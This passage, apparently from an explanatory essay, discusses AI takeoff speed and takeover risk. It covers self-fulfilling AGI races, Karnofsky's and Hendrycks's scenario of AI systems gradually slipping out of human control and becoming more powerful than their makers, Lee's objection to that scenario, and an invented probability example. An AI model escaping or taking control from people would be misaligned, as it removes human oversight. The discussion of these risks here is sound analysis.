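They also point out that belief in a coming transformation can help bring it about. If companies and governments think AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals. Fear of a German bomb spurred the Manhattan Project in the same way. If enough powerful people expect a fast takeoff because of a precedent, their belief could therefore make one somewhat more likely, even if the precedent was poor evidence for it.

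### Takeovers that do not need a fast takeoff

Some writers who fear an AI takeover do not expect a fast takeoff. Lee mentions Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who describe a world with billions of AI systems doing all kinds of work. In their scenario, people gradually lose control of these systems, which become richer and more powerful than their makers. *ai is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the effects of AI could arrive slowly and still be unlike those of any earlier technology.

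Lee also doubts this story. He argues that useful AI systems do not need long-term goals, since a self-driving taxi can steer itself while its passenger chooses the destination. His objection applies to takeover at any speed, so evidence about takeoff cannot settle it.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a takeover would follow half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones. At the start, each kind adds 5 percentage points to the risk, for a total of 10 percent. Once a company has built the machine, proving "never" wrong, the total rises to 16.7 percent, and half of it still comes from the slow cases. If later evidence ruled out the fast cases, the risk would fall back to 10 percent.
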